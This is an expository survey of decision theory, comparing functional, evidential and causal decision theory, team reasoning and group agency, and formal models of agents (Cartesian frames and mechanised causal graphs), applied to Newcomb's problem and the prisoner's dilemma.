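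Schwarz doubts that the way mathematicians use false suppositions can help work out what would happen if FDT's recommendation were different. Mathematicians suppose something false to derive a contradiction, and a contradiction implies everything. Supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing would then imply that the opaque box is empty, but also that it contains a million dollars. MacAskill objects that the laws of nature rely on mathematics, so the nearest world where a sum comes out differently might have no atoms, which would be just as useless for deciding how many boxes to take.

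Even if the supposition makes sense, it is unclear how much else it changes. Schwarz asks whether the agent can suppose that FDT recommends a different act in this problem while holding its recommendations for other problems fixed. If she can't, FDT will sometimes favour an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

Schwarz also objects that FDT counts too much as the chooser. When an agent considers choosing differently, she supposes that FDT has a different output, which changes what everyone who follows it does, not just what she does. In his example, a man wonders whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends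 that he have children. One reader objected that if each father's choice must match his son's, the story needs an endless line of ancestors, because a first father would have had no such reason to have children. Schwarz answered that he had meant the match to be likely, not certain.

Schwarz suggests supposing instead that "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem." Such agents exist, so this supposition is possible and doesn't require any mathematics to be false. It also makes the chooser a single person with his own dispositions again. The man's decision would then bear on his father's only if something about his own character did.

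### Near-copies and rough predictors

Most predictors would not need to run anything like the agent's function. MacAskill suggests that Scots might tend to take one box and English people two, so the predictor would only need to ask where someone comes from. Or the predictor might know how the agent has chosen before, or might paint the transparent box green because the agent can't resist green things. FDT would most naturally treat these links as mere correlations and recommend taking both boxes. Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that defenders of FDT could accept this. MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its appeal, because people who favour taking one box usually do so whether or not the predictor runs a simulation.

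He also thinks FDT's advice would have to jump at an arbitrary point. If a gene affects both how people choose and whether the opaque box is full, FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the gene affects the box through an observer, who checks for the gene and puts in the money if it will make the agent take one box. FDT presumably recommends taking one box, because someone is now predicting the agent. But the observer could be very simple and barely understand what he is doing. As the process that fills the box becomes gradually more sophisticated, FDT's advice has to change at some point, even though the physical difference there may be tiny.

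A defender of FDT replied that CDT's recommendations can also change abruptly, because a slight alteration to a coin can determine which of two causal arrangements is in place. This is a fair reply, but a causal decision theorist can usually say what changed, whereas a defender of FDT still has to say when an observer starts to depend on the agent's function.

Another critic points out that FDT becomes EDT without updating if ordinary probabilities decide how closely two functions match. The agent would ask how likely her brother is to cooperate given that her own function returns "cooperate". But if her output is also evidence that she has the gene, she should again give up smoking, which FDT was supposed to avoid. The critic then tries counting only evidence about what other algorithms do, not about genes. This fails if an algorithm checks whether she has the gene and makes her ill if she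 does. Her output is evidence about what that algorithm does, so she would again give up smoking.

### Pragmatic FDT

A recent proposal, pragmatic FDT, gives up on defining when two algorithms are the same. The agent uses CDT unless she can find a match between her own decision process and something in the world, and can gain from acting on it. She proceeds as follows:

1. She works out which act CDT recommends and what it is worth.
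2. She looks for processes elsewhere that probably mirror her own.
3. For each one, she works out the best way of choosing if the process really does mirror her, and weights the result by the probability that it does. Otherwise, she assumes that the world behaves as CDT expects.
4. She adopts the best option found this way if it is worth more than the act CDT recommends.

A process mirrors the agent's own if relabelling inputs and outputs can turn one process into the other. If f is the agent's function, g is the other process's function and φ is the relabelling, then g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x)) for every relevant input x. The two calculators meet this condition under a relabelling that leaves the inputs unchanged and reverses the sign of the outputs. The match can also be partial, since two negotiators could respond alike to a low offer and have nothing else in common.

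To find such matches, the agent uses the ordinary methods for judging whether two programs do the same thing. She can compare their code, or try many inputs in search of one on which they differ. If somebody claims to be a predictor, she can check his record and run randomised trials to find out whether he is tracking her decisions or only something correlated with them, such as a gene. Nobody has found a match with the American economy that an agent could exploit.

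Let q be the probability that the forecast mirrors her choice, and r the probability that the opaque box is full if it does not. For Newcomb's problem, the steps above give:

One box: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × r × $1,000,000

CDT's choice: r × $1,000,000 + $1,000

If she assumes that a follower of CDT would find the box empty, r is 0, and she should take one box whenever q is above 0.001. If r is 0.5, q has to be above 0.002. But if she is already certain that the box is full, r is 1, and she should take both boxes even if the predictor mirrors her perfectly. Presumably r is meant to describe what a follower of CDT would find, but then the agent has to calculate as if she were somebody else.

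The proposal allows its advice to change abruptly, and more than once, depending on how the predictor works. If the predictor goes by nationality, the agent takes both boxes, because her decision can't change her nationality. She usually also takes both if the predictor is a shrewd human judge of character. If the predictor simulates her, she takes one box, unless she can tell whether she is in the simulation. In that case, she takes one box inside the simulation and both outside it.

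This deals with MacAskill's calculators, but it makes the division of the agent depend on what she can find out and what she stands to gain. Of two equally accurate copies of her, only one may count as part of the chooser, either because she hasn't discovered the other or because she would gain nothing by acting on the other match. Kollin wanted to settle what the agent is before asking how well she does. A defender could answer that the copies exist either way, and that by searching she only learns which ones are worth taking into account.

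### My action and the computer's action

Jessica Taylor tries to preserve cooperation between twins without identifying the agent with a computation. She finds it unclear what it would mean to intervene on a logical fact. The agent in her subjective implication decision theory believes only that it runs on a particular computer, C, so that C observes whatever it observes and does whatever it does. The agent could discover that this belief is false. To choose, it works out what its beliefs imply about each available act and takes the act with the best result.

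In her version of the twins' problem, a second computer, C′, has the same starting state as C, works in the same way and receives the same observations. The agent gets 10 if C′ cooperates, plus 1 if C defects. It reasons in three steps:

- if I cooperate, C cooperates, because I run on C;
- if C cooperates, C′ does too, because the two computers are alike;
- so if I cooperate, I get 10, and by the same reasoning, if I defect, I get 1.

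A follower of CDT supposes a change in what C does. C′ is a separate machine, so its act stays the same, and defecting is better by 1. Taylor's agent supposes a change in "my action" and then works out what both machines do. The two theories differ because CDT treats an option as the act of a named body, while Taylor's treats it as a first-person act. Taylor's agent reasons the same way in Newcomb's problem. It believes that the predictor filled the box if and only if "I" will take only that box, so it takes one box.

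When a reader asked how this differed from EDT, Taylor agreed that the two were quite similar. Both differ from FDT in a case called XOR blackmail. You hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty then sends you a letter asking for $1,000. He writes that he sent it because either you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't.

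Given the letter, paying implies that the house is sound and refusing implies that it is infested. Taylor's agent and a follower of EDT both pay. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the tickle defence does not help, because the follower of EDT would pay even if she knew her own mind perfectly. A follower of FDT reasons that her output determines in which cases she receives the letter but has no effect on termites. If the probability of termites is t, paying whenever she gets the letter would cost her an extra (1 − t) × $1,000 on average and save her nothing, so she refuses.

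Reasoning by implication also has a technical flaw. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose the agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and proves that it won't take the $10. It can then prove that if it takes the $10, it will earn nothing, and it may take the $5 for that reason. Taylor noticed this problem after she set out the theory. The known remedy is for the agent to immediately take any action it proves it won't take. If its reasoning is sound, it will then never find such a proof.

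Near-copies are still a problem. If C′ matches C only 99% of the time, "I cooperate" no longer implies that C′ cooperates, and Taylor acknowledges that her rule is ambiguous when the agent has only partial knowledge. The natural extension would use the probability that C′ cooperates given that I do, as EDT does.

Taylor's agent also changes its mind in the coin-toss game. In her version, it is asked to pay $10 on one result and can win $1,000,000 on the other. Before the toss it would choose to pay, but after the losing result it refuses, because it now believes that paying will only cost it $10. She suspects that the cause is the assumption that an agent has a single life, with one observation and one action at each step. She thinks a consistent answer would probably need a different idea of personal identity.

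## The group as the one who chooses

Functional decision theory counts twins as one agent because they carry out the same computation. Two prisoners who reason differently are not one agent in that sense, but they might still act as a group, like two strangers who push a car together. Hurley (2003), in *The limits of individualism are not the limits of rationality*, argues that theories of rational choice fix the unit of agency at the individual, and that this is hard to justify. The unit of agency is whoever's options we are comparing. A group's acts also have consequences, and we can evaluate them as we do an individual's. Since one person can belong to several units at once, we have to ask which unit should act. Hurley thinks it is natural, and can be rational, to act as part of a group. She wants theorists to pay more attention to how units of agency form and how people come to act as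 part of one rather than another.

### What an individual compares and what a pair compares

Woodard's *Rationality and the Unit of Action* (2011) and Gold and Sugden's *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (2007) both use a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

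Row holds Column's choice fixed and compares cells vertically. Defecting gives Row 4 instead of 3 if Column cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if Column defects. Column makes the same comparisons horizontally. Woodard points out that neither player compares the two cells on the diagonal, where both cooperate or both defect. Neither player alone can move from one of these cells to the other, but the pair can, and both do better if both cooperate.

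The pair could also have one player cooperate and the other defect, so the diagonal comparison isn't quite enough to settle what the pair should do. Gold and Sugden note that the players must also judge these mixed outcomes to be worse for them as a pair than both cooperating. They are worse if the pair wants the highest total, since the total is 6 when both cooperate, 5 when one does and 4 when neither does. But if a defector got 7 from a cooperator instead of 4, the mixed outcomes would have a total of 8. The game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but a pair that wanted the highest total would have one player exploit the other.

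When people play a prisoner's dilemma once, anonymously and for money, typically 40% to 50% of them cooperate, according to a review that Gold and Sugden cite. An individualist can answer that the cooperators are making a mistake.

### The Hi-Lo game

That answer is not available in the Hi-Lo game, where the players have the same interests and nobody gains by exploiting anyone.

| | The other chooses high | The other chooses low |
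|---|---|---|
| You choose high | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| You choose low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

It seems obvious that both players should choose high, but according to Gold and Sugden, they cannot deduce this even if both are perfectly rational and each knows the other is. If you think the other player will choose high with probability q, then high is worth 2q to you and low is worth 1 − q, so high is better only if q is above 1/3. To estimate q, you might ask what the other player has reason to do, but that depends on what she expects you to do. If each of you expected the other to choose low, choosing low would be rational too.

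CDT therefore gives no advice here until you have some other basis for predicting the other player's choice. EDT recommends high if you think she will probably choose as you do, because both choosing high is better than both choosing low. If you regard her choice as unrelated to yours, EDT also gives no advice without another basis for predicting it.

People have little trouble with the game in practice. Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues gave 56 students two versions, one in which high paid ten times as much as low and another in which the ratio was 10 to 9. In each version, 54 chose high. This doesn't show that they were thinking as a group, because someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either option will also choose high. Gold and Sugden accept that theories of imperfect rationality can explain the choice this way, but they find it unsatisfactory to need one for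 such a simple game.

### Reasoning as a team

Gold and Sugden's alternative is team reasoning, in which each player asks "What should we do?" and then does her part. They write it as an inference, where S is a group, U measures how well an outcome serves the group's goal, and A is a combination of acts, one for each member.

1. I am a member of S.
2. It is common knowledge in S that every member identifies with S.
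3. It is common knowledge in S that every member wants U to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge in S that A gives a higher U than any other combination.
5. So I should do my part in A.

To identify with S is to think of it as a single agent with a single goal. Something is common knowledge if it is true, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In Hi-Lo, the inference leads both players to choose high. In the prisoner's dilemma, it leads them to cooperate if U is their total payoff. If S has only one member, the inference is ordinary individual reasoning.

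A prisoner can reason as an individual that she should defect and as a team member that she should cooperate. Gold and Sugden think both inferences are valid and do not contradict each other, because one assumes that I am the agent and the other assumes that we are, so nobody can use both at once. Reasoning about the best means to an end has to begin with some agent, so the prisoner cannot use it to decide which agent to begin with. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson likewise holds that a person must settle who she is before she can know which principle of choice is rational for her. Anderson hopes that further principles will determine which groups people should identify with.

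### Finding the other members

The inference above works only if everybody in the group identifies with it. In 1980 the philosopher Donald Regan proposed a procedure for situations where some people are willing to cooperate and others are not. His cooperative utilitarian wants the best consequences for everyone, and proceeds as follows:

1. He holds himself ready to cooperate with anyone else who is willing and able to.
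2. He identifies the other cooperators.
3. He takes the behaviour of everyone else as given, and works out the best pattern of behaviour for the cooperators.
4. He does his part in that pattern.

Regan's cooperator identifies the others by how they make decisions, without first predicting what they will choose. He needs to know only that each of them will act on the best plan as they see it. In Hi-Lo, two such people both choose high.

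J. V. Howard's 1988 rule has a stricter test for partners. It applies to players who can detect each other's decision rules, and a player who follows it cooperates if and only if the other player has the same rule. Two such players get 3 each. Howard showed that a player can compare the two rules without first working out what either recommends, so the players can avoid an endless regress in which each has to predict the other's choice before making their own.

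The rule could still miss willing partners. If two players' rules differed only in an irrelevant detail, and each rule required an exact match, both players would defect. A causal decision theorist would also object that a player who has recognised a partner could get 4 instead of 3 by defecting. A defender of the rule can reply that a player who would defect then doesn't have the rule, and that the other player would have noticed. Parfit's hitchhiker, once he reaches the city, is in much the same position as the player who has recognised a partner.

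The economist Michael Bacharach thought that whether a person identifies with a group depends on how she frames the situation, and that she does not choose the frame. A game is more likely to make people think as "we" if it has an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other possible outcome. Let ω be the probability that any given player thinks this way. Someone who thinks this way has some sense of how large ω is, though Bacharach did not assume that players can recognise each other. She looks for the best instructions to give to all the players who think as "we", assuming the rest will act as individuals.

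In the prisoner's dilemma, her conclusion depends on what the pair wants. If it wants the highest total, every act of cooperation adds 1. Telling both players to cooperate is then worth 4 + 2ω on average, compared with 4 for telling them to defect, so it is better however small ω is. But suppose the pair wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible. That player gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so telling both to cooperate is worth:

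3ω² + 2ω(1 − ω) + 2(1 − ω)² = 2 − 2ω + 3ω²

This is better than the 2 they get by defecting only if ω is above 2/3. Bacharach offered his theory to explain why many people cooperate in experiments and many others defect. If the 40% to 50% who cooperate are the ones who think as "we", then ω is only 0.4 to 0.5, which is too low for them to be looking after the worse-off player, at least with these payoffs.

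Robert Sugden's version requires more assurance. A person who endorses team reasoning commits herself to it, but she doesn't have to act on that commitment until she has reason to believe the other members have made it too. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that comes into force only when enough countries have ratified it. She may get this assurance from experience, for example by seeing that strangers generally give directions when people ask. Sugden claims only that many people accept team reasoning, not that it is valid.

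The procedures differ most when the other player is certain to defect. Regan's cooperator still cooperates, because this raises the total from 4 to 5, even though he gets only 1 of the 5. Howard's player defects. In Sugden's version, team reasoning gives no recommendation, so the player may reason as an individual and defect.

### Joining a pattern without joining a group agent

Woodard separates the question of who acts from the question of what gives someone a reason to act. His "unit of action" is the whole stretch of behaviour whose goodness or rightness gives someone a reason for or against an act. Hurley had tended to call this the "unit of agency", which suggests that a larger unit of action requires a larger agent. Woodard calls that idea the mirroring assumption and thinks it could be false. A person might have a reason to do her part in a good pattern of behaviour as long as the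 people involved could all carry it out, even if they have no prospect of becoming one agent.

In Woodard's example, Art and Susie have arranged to meet for lunch but have forgotten where. They cannot contact each other, and both would rather meet in the park than in the café. If Art tries to predict where Susie will go by working out her reasons, his reasoning becomes circular, as in Hi-Lo. But he may have a reason to go to the park simply because this is his part in the best thing the two of them could do. Woodard calls this a pattern-based reason. An act-based reason, by contrast, depends on how good or right Art's own act would be, including its consequences.

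The social theorist Jon Elster has suggested that such reasoning involves magical thinking, as though Art could make Susie go to the park by going there himself. Woodard replies that Art's reason depends on what Susie could do, not on how she would respond to his choice. People deciding between two acts do not ask which one they will do, because the answer wouldn't help them decide. Likewise, if Art is assessing combinations of his choice and Susie's, predicting her choice wouldn't help him.

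This reply also shows how pattern-based reasons differ from EDT. A follower of EDT cooperates with her twin, but she would defect against a stranger whose choice she considered unrelated to her own. A pattern-based reason to cooperate would be the same in both cases.

Ignoring what other people will do can be dangerous, though. Suppose it would be best if everyone in Britain drove on the right, because British drivers would then have fewer accidents abroad. One driver who did so alone would cause a disaster. Woodard lists four ways to answer this charge of recklessness:

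- Pattern-based reasons might exist only where the others are cooperative, as in Regan's procedure.
- The best set of rules might include one that tells people to break the other rules when this is necessary to avoid disaster.
- Pattern-based reasons might apply only to very important kinds of act. Someone who follows Kant might refuse to lie whatever the consequences, without thinking the same about which side of the road to use.
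- Both kinds of reason might count. The driver would then have a pattern-based reason to drive on the right and a much stronger act-based reason to stay on the left.

Woodard prefers to count both kinds of reason. This handles the driver's case easily, but it is less helpful in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player has a pattern-based reason to cooperate and an act-based reason to defect. Woodard accepts that his answer also needs an account of how the two kinds of reason interact.

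A single person's acts can form a pattern too. Suppose an editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, and worst if he accepted and didn't write it, which is what would happen if he accepted. Some philosophers therefore say he should decline. Others say he should accept because he could write the review, and Woodard takes them to be extending the unit of action to include what he does later. Meacham's cohesive decision theory did the same for the alcoholic, on which he should go to the bar and not drink.

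### Acting together for separate ends

For Hurley (2005), the unit that acts doesn't have to be the unit whose preferences count. In *Rational Agency, Cooperation and Mind-reading*, she describes her topic as "collective means, not collective ends". We work out the consequences of what a unit does by taking everything outside it as given, and we can then evaluate those consequences by the goals of the whole unit or of its parts. So two prisoners could act as a pair even if each cares only about his own sentence.

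This works well in Hi-Lo, where each player's own goals are best met when both choose high. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players' separate goals are enough to rule out mutual defection, since each would do better if both cooperated. But none of the three remaining outcomes is better for both players than another. Row would most like to defect while Column cooperates, and Column would most like the reverse. The pair needs something more to settle on mutual cooperation, such as a shared goal or a rule that it must treat its members equally.

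Bacharach's team members share the goal of making U as high as possible. Sugden's team member accepts U as the group's objective and is ready to do her part, but she needn't want to pursue it if the others don't.

### Whether a predictor can be a partner

EDT recommends cooperating with a twin, taking one box and giving up smoking for the same kind of reason. Most people find some of these recommendations much more appealing than others. Hurley (1991), in *Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action*, suggests that they are drawn to cooperation. Two prisoners can together bring about an outcome they agree on, and in her view this makes cooperating attractive, whether or not one prisoner's choice is evidence of the other's. In the smoking case there is nobody to cooperate with, so giving up smoking has little appeal.

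According to Hurley, one-boxing may appeal to people because they naturally assume that they share a similar power with the predictor. She calls this assumption unwarranted, so her account explains the appeal of one-boxing without giving people a good reason to do it.

Lewis thought Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma were the same problem, differing only in "inessential trappings." If Hurley is right, at least one of the differences matters. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other prisoner gets a million dollars if you leave your thousand. But a predictor who only wants to be right would be just as pleased to predict two-boxing correctly as one-boxing, so it has no reason to want to cooperate with you.

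Other predictors might. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, argues that in some versions both the chooser and the predictor would rather have one-boxing and a forecast of one-boxing than two-boxing and a forecast of two-boxing. For example, imagine a kindly predictor who gets 2 for a correct forecast and an extra 1 if the chooser receives the million:

| | Predictor forecasts one-boxing | Predictor forecasts two-boxing |
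|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000; predictor gets 3 | $0; predictor gets 0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000; predictor gets 1 | $1,000; predictor gets 2 |

Two-boxing is better for the chooser whatever the forecast, and if she will take both boxes, the predictor does best to forecast that. Yet the chooser and the predictor would both prefer the top left cell to the bottom right one, so, like the two prisoners, they could gain by cooperating.

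Even with this predictor, the case for one-boxing depends on whose goals count. If the pair cares only about the chooser's winnings, the best combination is for the predictor to forecast one-boxing and for her to take both boxes, which pays $1,001,000. The best combination has her take one box only if the pair also gives enough weight to a correct forecast. If the predictor isn't a cooperator, Regan's procedure treats the forecast as given, and the chooser is the only cooperator. She should then take both boxes if her winnings are all that matter.

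Hurley's diagnosis fits the fact that people are drawn to one-boxing even when they know nothing about what the predictor wants. But they may simply have noticed that one-boxers tend to end up rich, without imagining any cooperation.

### An experiment on voting

Hurley also cites an experiment that the psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky published in 1984. Participants imagined that they supported one of two parties in a fictional country. Each party had four million supporters, and another four million voters supported neither. Some participants read that these unaligned voters would split evenly, so the result would depend on which party's supporters turned out in greater numbers. Others read that the two parties' supporters would turn out equally, so the result would depend on the unaligned voters. In both versions, the winner would lead by hundreds of thousands of votes.

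A single vote would therefore not have changed the result in either case, so CDT gives no more reason to vote in one than in the other. But participants were more willing to vote after reading that the result depended on supporters like themselves. EDT can explain this, because a supporter's decision to vote is evidence that similar people will vote too. Hurley's account can also explain it, because a supporter can regard winning the election as something that she and the other supporters do together. The experiment doesn't favour either explanation, because a voter's fellow supporters are both the people most like her and the people she could cooperate with.

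Another experiment in the same paper is harder to reconcile with Hurley's account. Students put an arm in painfully cold water before and after exercise. Some had heard that being able to bear the cold for longer after exercise was a sign of a healthy heart, and others had heard the opposite. The students tended to change how long they held out in whichever direction they believed was good news. Like the smoker, they had nobody to cooperate with, yet they behaved as if producing the right evidence could improve their hearts. Most denied having done this on purpose. People may pursue good news without noticing it, and still find it a poor reason to give up cigarettes when they think about the smoker's case explicitly.

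## Writing a division of the agent down exactly

One prisoner, two prisoners together, and one moment of a prisoner's life can each count as the chooser. Philosophers have mostly described these choosers in separate vocabularies, which makes it hard to say exactly how they differ. Two formal languages can describe several of them in the same situation. A Cartesian frame lists what an agent can choose and what it must take as given. A mechanised causal graph includes both an agent's decision and the rule that produces it, so we can specify which one the agent is choosing.

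### Options, environments and worlds

Garrabrant and colleagues define a Cartesian frame over a set of possible worlds as a set of options for the agent, a set of possible environments, and a function that gives the world resulting from each option in each environment. A frame can be drawn as a table with a row for each option and a column for each environment. The environment includes everything the agent does not choose, such as what other people do. Two rows that lead to the same world in every column count as one option, and duplicate columns count as one environment.

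Rohin Shah explains the idea in his Alignment Newsletter with a game in which Alice and Bob can each press a button. There are only two possible worlds, one where the button is down and one where it is up. If Alice and Bob form a single agent, the environment makes no difference:

| The team | The only environment |
|---|---|
| Press | Down |
| Don't press | Up |

Alice and Bob have four joint acts, but three of them put the button down, so those three count as one option. If Alice alone is the agent, Bob belongs to the environment:

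| Alice | Bob presses | Bob doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| Press | Down | Down |
| Don't press | Down | Up |

An agent can ensure a fact if one of its rows makes the fact true in every column, and can prevent it if one of its rows makes it false in every column. It controls the fact if it can do both. The team controls whether the button goes down. Alice can ensure that the button goes down, but she can't prevent it, because Bob may press the button.

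Splitting the team loses information. Alice's and Bob's frames each show that something besides that person can push the button down, but they would look the same whether or not a third person, Charlie, could also press it. They therefore don't show whether Alice and Bob together control the button. The information is lost because the worlds leave out who pressed. If they included it, Alice's table would contain four different worlds (both pressed, only she did, only Bob did, or nobody did), and Charlie's presses would appear as further worlds. One could then reconstruct the team's frame from Alice's and Bob's.

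### Fewer options or less refined options

An agent can be part of a larger agent in two ways, which Garrabrant (2020), in *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, distinguishes. An additive subagent faces the same environment as the larger agent but has fewer options. A multiplicative subagent has less refined options. Its choice settles only part of what the larger agent does, and the rest becomes part of its environment. Ignoring duplicate rows and columns, the definitions are:

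- Additive: the larger agent chooses y from a set Y, the environment is z, and the world is f(y, z). The subagent chooses from a smaller set contained in Y.
- Multiplicative: the larger agent chooses both x and y, the environment is z, and the world is f(x, y, z). The subagent chooses only x, and its environment consists of y and z.

A hitchhiker who has bound himself to pay is an additive subagent of his earlier self, and Alice is a multiplicative subagent of her team.

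Both kinds can also exist within one mind. In an example based on Shah's, Alice can cook curry or soup, or eat at a Thai or a Greek restaurant. If she commits to eating out, she has two options left, and each determines what she does for dinner. Suppose instead that one part of her mind decides whether to cook or eat out, and another decides the details. The second part has four options, such as "curry if we cook, Thai if we eat out", but none determines whether she eats at home. The tickle defence divides the smoker in roughly this way, by treating her beliefs and desires as part of the environment and only the act as hers.

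Garrabrant and colleagues prove that you can get from an agent to any of its subagents in two steps, first removing options and then moving part of the choice into the environment. For example, when a group of children choosing between baseball and football settles on football, the group has fewer options. Each player then controls only part of what the team does.

The same method can describe a person over time. In Shah's example, Alice begins a game of chess by choosing a plan for all her moves. Each move becomes part of the environment once she has made it. The Alice who is about to make her third move is therefore a multiplicative subagent of the Alice who chose the plan. She no longer controls her first two moves, but she can now observe Bob's first two. In these terms, Hedden evaluates the later Alice's choices, and Meacham evaluates the plan.

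### Newcomb's problem in three frames

Garrabrant and colleagues use Newcomb's problem to introduce their tables, with the contents of the opaque box as the environment:

| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This frame contains four worlds. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column, so one can argue for two-boxing by dominance without knowing how likely the columns are.

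Their paper does not draw the problem in any other way, but one can construct other frames from its definitions as an illustration. Suppose the predictor is perfect, and include only the two worlds in which the forecast is right:

| | The only environment |
|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 |

The agent in this frame controls whether the box is full. The dominance argument for two-boxing compares the two acts with the box's contents held fixed. It doesn't apply here because the contents differ between the two acts in every column, and one-boxing pays $999,000 more.

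Both frames can be derived from a larger agent that chooses both the contents of the box and the act, and so has four options. Moving the contents into the environment gives the four-world frame, whose agent is a multiplicative subagent of the larger one. Removing the two options in which the forecast is wrong gives the two-world frame, whose agent is an additive subagent. Neither of these two agents is a subagent of the other. A single prisoner and a pair of prisoners who must act alike are related in the same way, with the larger agent being a pair free to choose any of the four joint acts.

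According to *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, a list of the theory's main terms, every agent is a subagent of one that can choose any possible world outright. Sharing a larger agent therefore doesn't give either frame a special status.

If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, all four worlds are possible, and the two-world frame leaves some of them out. But one can also sort the four worlds by whether the forecast is right:

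| | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act is now better in both columns. If the forecast is 99% likely to be right whichever act the agent chooses, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, the same as in EDT.

A causal decision theorist will object that this table hides the fact that taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box contains. Schmidtz and Wright raised a similar objection to the corresponding table for two prisoners. The objection is good if CDT is correct, but it relies on facts about causation that the table doesn't include. Cartesian frames also don't yet include probabilities, which Garrabrant and colleagues leave for later work, so the frames can't express the difference between Pr(K | A) and Pr(K), on which CDT and EDT disagree.

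### Seeing a box without observing it

In this theory, an agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its options a and b, it also has an option that amounts to "a if the fact holds, otherwise b". *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) proves that an agent cannot both observe and control the same fact, except in trivial cases.

This has an odd consequence for transparent boxes. As another illustration, suppose a perfect predictor fills the right-hand box if and only if the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing that box full. An agent that chooses its policy beforehand then has these options:

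| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| Take one box whatever is inside | Full; takes one box; $1,000,000 |
| Take one box if it is full, both if it is empty | Full; takes one box; $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes if it is full, one if it is empty | Empty; takes one box; $0 |
| Take both boxes whatever is inside | Empty; takes both boxes; $1,000 |

The agent controls whether the box is full, so it cannot observe this in Garrabrant's sense, even though it will be looking at the box. To observe it, the agent would need an option equivalent to choosing the policy that leaves the box empty if the box is full, and the policy that fills it if the box is empty. That option is impossible, because the box would be empty if it was full and full if it was empty.

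For the later self already standing in front of the boxes, the contents are part of the environment. She can observe but not control them.

### A node for the rule behind the decision

A causal graph can express what the tables leave out. Newcomb's problem is awkward to draw as a graph because the decision and the prediction are correlated but neither causes the other. Spohn dealt with this by adding a node for the agent's decision situation. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) does it more systematically, giving every ordinary node a second node, its mechanism, which determines how that node responds to its causes. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's decision rule, which is the same as the agent's policy when the problem has only one decision.

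The main arrows in Newcomb's problem are:

decision rule → decision → payoff

decision rule → method of prediction → prediction → payoff

Decision theories differ in which node they suppose a change in, and in how they suppose it. Conditioning on a node means supposing that one has learned its value, which can also change one's beliefs about its causes. Intervening on it, again written do(...), cuts the arrows leading into it, so only its effects change. If D is the decision, R the decision rule, o what the agent has observed and U the payoff, the theories maximise these quantities:

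EDT: E(U | D = d, o)

CDT: E(U | do(D = d), o)

FDT: E(U | do(R = r))

In Newcomb's problem, a follower of EDT takes one box because she treats her decision as evidence about her rule, and so about the prediction. A follower of CDT cuts the arrow from her rule to her decision, so her decision is no longer evidence about the prediction, and she takes both boxes. A follower of FDT changes the rule, which affects the payoff through both her decision and the prediction, so she takes one box.

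When the boxes are transparent, the graph has an extra arrow from the prediction to the decision, because the agent sees the result of the prediction before she chooses. EDT and CDT both condition on what she sees, which fixes the prediction. FDT does not, so a change in the rule can still change the prediction, and FDT still recommends taking one box.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that choosing the rule is not enough to produce this result. The agent also has to stop conditioning on what she has seen. If she supposed a different rule but still knew that the box was full, it would stay full under every rule she considered. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, an agent who leaves the $1,000 only when she sees the million can expect $990,010, while one who always takes both boxes can expect $11,000. The first figure includes $10 from the 1% of cases where she finds the box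 empty and takes the $1,000.

### Twins, and the arrows between their rules

Two people can agree on which node the agent chooses and still disagree about what depends on it. Suppose twins in a prisoner's dilemma run on the same source code. In a physical graph, the code is a common cause of both twins' rules, so intervening on one twin's rule changes only what that twin does. In a logical graph, changing one twin's rule means changing how the code works wherever it runs, so an arrow goes from that twin's rule to the other's. FDT uses the logical graph and recommends cooperation. An updateless form of CDT, which also chooses the rule but uses the physical graph, recommends defection.

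MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories in two ways. The first is by whether the theory uses conditioning, intervention in a physical graph, or intervention in a logical graph. The second is by whether the agent chooses a decision based on what it has observed, or chooses a rule for making decisions without regard to what it has observed.

| Theory | Operation | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twins |
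|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the decision and observations | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervenes on the decision, conditions on observations | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | As CDT, but in a logical graph | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Intervenes on the rule | One box | One box | Defect |
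| FDT | Intervenes on the rule in a logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

(One sentence of the paper has CDT taking one transparent box, which must be a slip, since its own table says otherwise.)

Garrabrant's grid had eight theories because it treated whether the agent was a body or a computation as a separate question. MacDermott and colleagues think this makes no difference to someone who conditions on their decision, because evidence about what I decide now is also evidence about what agents like me decide in such situations. Two pairs of theories therefore merge, leaving six.

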